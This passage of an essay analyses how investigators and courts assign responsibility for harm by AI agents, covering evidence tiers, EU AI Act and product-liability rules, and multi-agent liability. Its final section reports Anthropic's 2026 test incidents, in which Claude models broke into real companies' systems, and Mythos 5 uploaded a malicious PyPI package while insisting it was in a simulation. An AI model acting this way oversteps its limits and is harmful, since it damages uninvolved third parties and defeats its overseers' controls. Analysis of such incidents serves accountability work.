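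The other objection is that parties with different interests and values will never agree on the weights. Hu and colleagues accept this and argue that the disagreement should be in the open, with each field's governing bodies setting the weights. This is better than hiding a value judgment inside a score, but it leaves the hardest part to those bodies, and a supplier facing a large bill will dispute the weights however openly they were chosen.

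### How much evidence it takes to name somebody

HANSARD handles this step more cautiously. Sardianos and colleagues trace accountability from agents to parties through the graph's delegation edges, and weight it by foreseeability and by who could have intervened. They give no formula for the weights. Instead, they limit what an investigator may claim by the quality of the evidence:

| Tier | Evidence | What an investigator may claim |
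|---|---|---|
| E0 | a plausible story based on the trace | nothing yet, only a hypothesis to test |
| E1 | a sealed record from one recorder, with proof that entries are unaltered and none are missing | what the record contains, and what to repair |
| E2 | E1 plus re-runs, with a margin of error and a statement of how far the search for causes went | that something caused the harm |
| E3 | E2 plus confirmation from independent recorders in other organisations | that a named party is answerable |

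The tier depends on preparation before the incident. A company with no sealed recording can't get past E0, however hard it investigates afterwards, and E3 requires the organisations to have agreed in advance to publish commitments to their logs. If the search finds no cause, the investigator has to report how far the search went and can't present the result as an exoneration.

Sardianos and colleagues worry that E1 evidence will be common and easy to produce, and that investigators will use it to accuse people with far too much confidence. This worry is reasonable, because a sealed log that ends in "c approved" looks very persuasive even though it doesn't show that c's approval made a difference.

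However, applying the tiers strictly would rule out some good evidence. Suppose the company in the payment case has only ordinary logs, but the supplier admits that both reviewers were its product and that both approved the change. The case would stay at E0, although nobody disputes those facts. A supplier could also try to avoid blame by refusing to take part in the shared recording, which would keep every finding below E3. Courts don't have to accept this, since they can hear witnesses, order a party to hand over documents and draw conclusions from a refusal. It makes more sense to assign a tier to each claim than to the whole case. For example, the claim that the account number came from the email may be well supported even if it is still a guess that c would have refused without the contractor's name.

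### European law in December 2026

Several duties in the EU's AI Act would help with an investigation, but most don't apply yet. The duties cover *high-risk* systems, which are either safety-related parts of regulated products or systems for listed sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing.

| Article | What it requires | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | the system must be able to log events automatically | December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, August 2, 2028 for regulated products |
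| 14 | people must be able to oversee the system, override it and stop it | the same |
| 26(6) | the organisation using the system must keep the logs it controls for at least six months | the same |
| 73 | the provider must report serious incidents | August 2, 2026 |

The first three were due to apply from August 2026 for the listed uses. The European Union postponed them in an amending regulation in July 2026, blaming late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems had come out by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated that month.

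The postponement also affects Article 73, although that article isn't in the postponed part. It applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk now start in December 2027, so providers probably have nothing to report under it before then. Systems already on the market when the rules start are mostly exempt until somebody significantly changes their design. One unit sold before that date exempts later units of the same model, so an unchanged reviewer could stay outside the rules for years. But systems meant for public authorities have to comply by August 2030.

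Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires logs that help to identify risks and to monitor the system in use. It doesn't require hash chains, links between entries, or enough detail for a re-run. Article 26(6) requires users to keep logs for at least six months, but only the logs under their own control. Sardianos and colleagues consider six months short compared with how long intruders go unnoticed and how long lawsuits take. In a chain like the payment system, the reviewers' supplier would hold their logs and have a similar duty to keep them, but no one would have to combine them with the user's logs.

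Article 73, *Reporting of serious incidents*, requires much weaker evidence of causation than HANSARD. The provider has to report as soon as it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident "or the reasonable likelihood of such a link", and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident, with shorter limits for some incidents. A provider that waited for E2 evidence could easily miss the deadline. The weaker requirement suits the purpose because a report isn't a finding of fault. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists early warning as the first aim and clear accountability, mainly for providers, as the second.

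None of these duties would probably apply to the payment fraud anyway, because paying invoices isn't on the list of high-risk uses.

The AI Act doesn't give victims a right to compensation. The proposed AI Liability Directive was meant to make it easier for them to sue, partly by letting courts presume a causal link unless the defendant disproved it. The Commission withdrew the proposal, and the formal notice appeared in October 2025. Hu and colleagues still discuss the presumption as if it could apply, so that part of their legal argument is out of date.

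The new Product Liability Directive, which the EU adopted in 2024, did become law. It covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and it treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A person who has suffered harm doesn't have to prove negligence, only that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. Two sets of rules in it matter for provenance:

- *Disclosure.* Once the claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order has to be proportionate and take trade secrets into account.
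- *Presumptions.* The court presumes a defect if the defendant doesn't disclose that evidence, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If the product was defective and the damage is typical of such a defect, the court presumes the causal link as well. It can also presume either or both when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that they are likely.

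The defendant can rebut all of these presumptions, but a supplier whose agent injured somebody may need its own logs to show that the agent worked properly. The directive therefore gives suppliers a reason to keep good records, whereas under ordinary rules a supplier with no logs may benefit from the claimant's inability to prove anything.

The company in the payment case can't use the directive, which compensates only natural persons, and mainly for injury, damage to private property and loss of private data. It would have to rely on its contracts and national law. It should therefore have put the disclosure duty into those contracts, for example by requiring each supplier to hand over its logs within a fixed time after a suspected fraud.

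### When agents choose other agents

The payment company at least chose its suppliers. Srinivasan, in a June 2026 post on the website of the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, considers systems in which a coordinating agent picks specialist agents from other companies while it is running. She argues that this causes trouble for several American legal doctrines:

- The *component parts* doctrine deals with products that somebody assembled from known parts. Here, the coordinator's developer never specified which agents would take part, so it is unclear whether it counts as the assembler.
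- *Respondeat superior*, under which an employer answers for an employee's acts, needs a principal who authorised the work. A chain of agents hiring other agents can run across several companies without anyone having approved the last link.
- *Joint tortfeasor* rules let a court hold several wrongdoers liable for one harm, but the claimant still has to connect each of them to it. Srinivasan thinks this is nearly impossible without a record of what passed between the agents at each handoff.

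California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Srinivasan points out that the law doesn't settle how to divide liability when three companies' agents interact, so each company can still argue that another company's AI caused the harm.

Her argument is weakest on authorisation. Although nobody chose the particular combination of agents, whoever let the coordinator choose them could have limited it to an approved list. A company that lets a manager hire any contractor without checks is in a similar position. The problem of missing records is more serious.

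She proposes compulsory logging at every handoff, a standard identity that links each agent to its developer, and explicit rules for dividing liability. The rules she suggests are joint liability, shares in proportion to fault, or a rebuttable presumption that the coordinator's developer is mainly responsible. The identity standard would help even in the payment case, by linking both reviewers to their common supplier. The presumption would at least give the victim somebody to sue, but it might be hard on a coordinator's developer whose software passed the job to a reputable specialist that then failed.

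### Does a court need a number?

The law often doesn't require exact shares of responsibility, at least at first. Under *joint and several liability*, a claimant can recover the whole loss from any one of the liable parties. The Product Liability Directive uses this rule when several businesses are liable for the same damage. An injured person would have to show that each defendant's product was defective and caused the harm, but not that one of them was responsible for exactly a third of it.

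Courts assign each party a numerical share of responsibility later, when the defendant who paid wants the others to contribute. They also do so when the claimant was partly at fault, and under rules that make each defendant pay only its own share. If the payment company sues the reviewers' supplier, the supplier will point to the missing phone call and ask the court to reduce the damages.

Courts have long produced such percentages without a Shapley value. In England, courts applying the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 order whatever contribution is just and equitable, given the extent of each party's responsibility. Judges consider both how blameworthy each party was and how much it contributed causally, but the formulas measure only causal contribution. The payment supplier's share is 1/3 when the investigator counts suppliers, but a judge who thought that p had only followed its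 instructions might well assign its supplier no share.

A calculated share could still be useful as a check. If a settlement gives the reviewers' supplier 5 per cent because "there were two of them", the calculated share of 1/3 shows what is wrong with that argument. Insurers and suppliers could also agree on a formula in their contracts, which would bind them even if it were a bit crude. But it makes little sense to spend 36,600 dollars on re-runs to divide a loss of 40,000 dollars more precisely, especially when the judge may adjust the result for fault.

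### Anthropic's cybersecurity tests

These distinctions can be applied to a series of incidents in 2026. Anthropic had its Claude models take part in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a target machine and find hidden text. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but because of a misconfiguration they did, and they broke into real companies' systems. Each run involved a single instance of Claude, so this isn't a multi-agent case, but several organisations had a part in it.

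Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that built the test environment. It judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. Anthropic revised that judgement in September, in a longer assessment that also covered a fourth incident. It concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way about whether their surroundings were real and had pursued the task recklessly.

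Anthropic acknowledges that its first account relied too heavily on the model's own statements when it made strong claims about the model's beliefs. Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, the public store of Python packages, kept writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later showed other copies of the model each tool result from the run, one at a time, and they judged 79 per cent of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgement for about 1 per cent of its actions.

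The re-runs produced better evidence of causation:

| Possible cause | What Anthropic found | Who controlled it |
|---|---|---|
| the open internet connection | it believes that isolated environments would have prevented all the incidents | Irregular and Anthropic |
| no clear limit on targets | a note forbidding access stopped Claude Opus 4.7's attacks in every re-run | Anthropic, which wrote the prompt |
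| no easy way to give up | a research model abandoned the task in every re-run once it had a command for doing so, if the test came soon after its target went down | whoever set up the exercise |
| Mythos 5's training | a version with more alignment training scored 2.8 on average for biased reasoning, against 4.1 for the released model (lower is better) | Anthropic |

The open connection and the models' decisions were both necessary, so each is a but-for cause with a degree of responsibility of 1. It is therefore a mistake to blame only the configuration or only the models.

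The research model stopped its attack when it recognised a real company, which the July account treated as an encouraging sign. But when Anthropic re-ran the model from that point, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of attempts, so its stopping in the recorded run may have been luck.

In July, Anthropic thought that a prompt with clear limits would probably have kept the models off the internet. A test on Mythos 5 casts some doubt on this. When Anthropic inserted a reminder of the limits into the model's run, the model stopped 90 per cent of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40 per cent of the time if it came three turns earlier. The real runs had hundreds or thousands of actions. An instruction at the start might work better than a reminder to a model that is already misbehaving, but these results give little reason to count on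 it.

If part of the blame falls on a contractor's misconfiguration and part on "the model's decisions", the model's part has to go to whoever was responsible for its behaviour, because the model can't answer for anything. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5 and released the one without certain alignment exercises, partly because its employees found that version much more usable. It now calls leaving the exercises out a mistake. Anthropic had also described milder forms of both problems in earlier reports on its models, so it would struggle to argue that recklessness was unforeseeable, although its tests had never included this combination of circumstances.

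Some of the victims' security weaknesses were also causes. The models got in through weak passwords, among other things, and stronger ones might have kept them out. But few people would hold a company answerable for a break-in because it had a weak password. The company owed better security to its customers, not to Anthropic.

It is still undecided how much of the remaining responsibility belongs to Irregular. Both firms could have checked the connections and watched the logs more closely. Anthropic says it is approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible, following the engineering practice of reviewing failures without assigning blame. That is a sensible way to get things fixed, but it doesn't establish what duties each firm owed or to whom, and a court wouldn't have to treat it as if it did.

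A separate incident makes it harder to blame the configuration for everything. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body whose testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

Most of the evidence so far comes from Anthropic, which is one of the parties whose conduct is in question. It has published the Mythos 5 transcript and agreed to let METR, an independent evaluator, examine the transcripts and interview its staff. This is a real check on Anthropic's interpretation, but METR will mostly be reading records that Anthropic kept. Anthropic's first search missed the set of transcripts that contained the fourth incident, so other relevant transcripts may be missing too. An investigator would also want logs from PyPI and from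 the companies the models broke into, as an independent record of what the models did.
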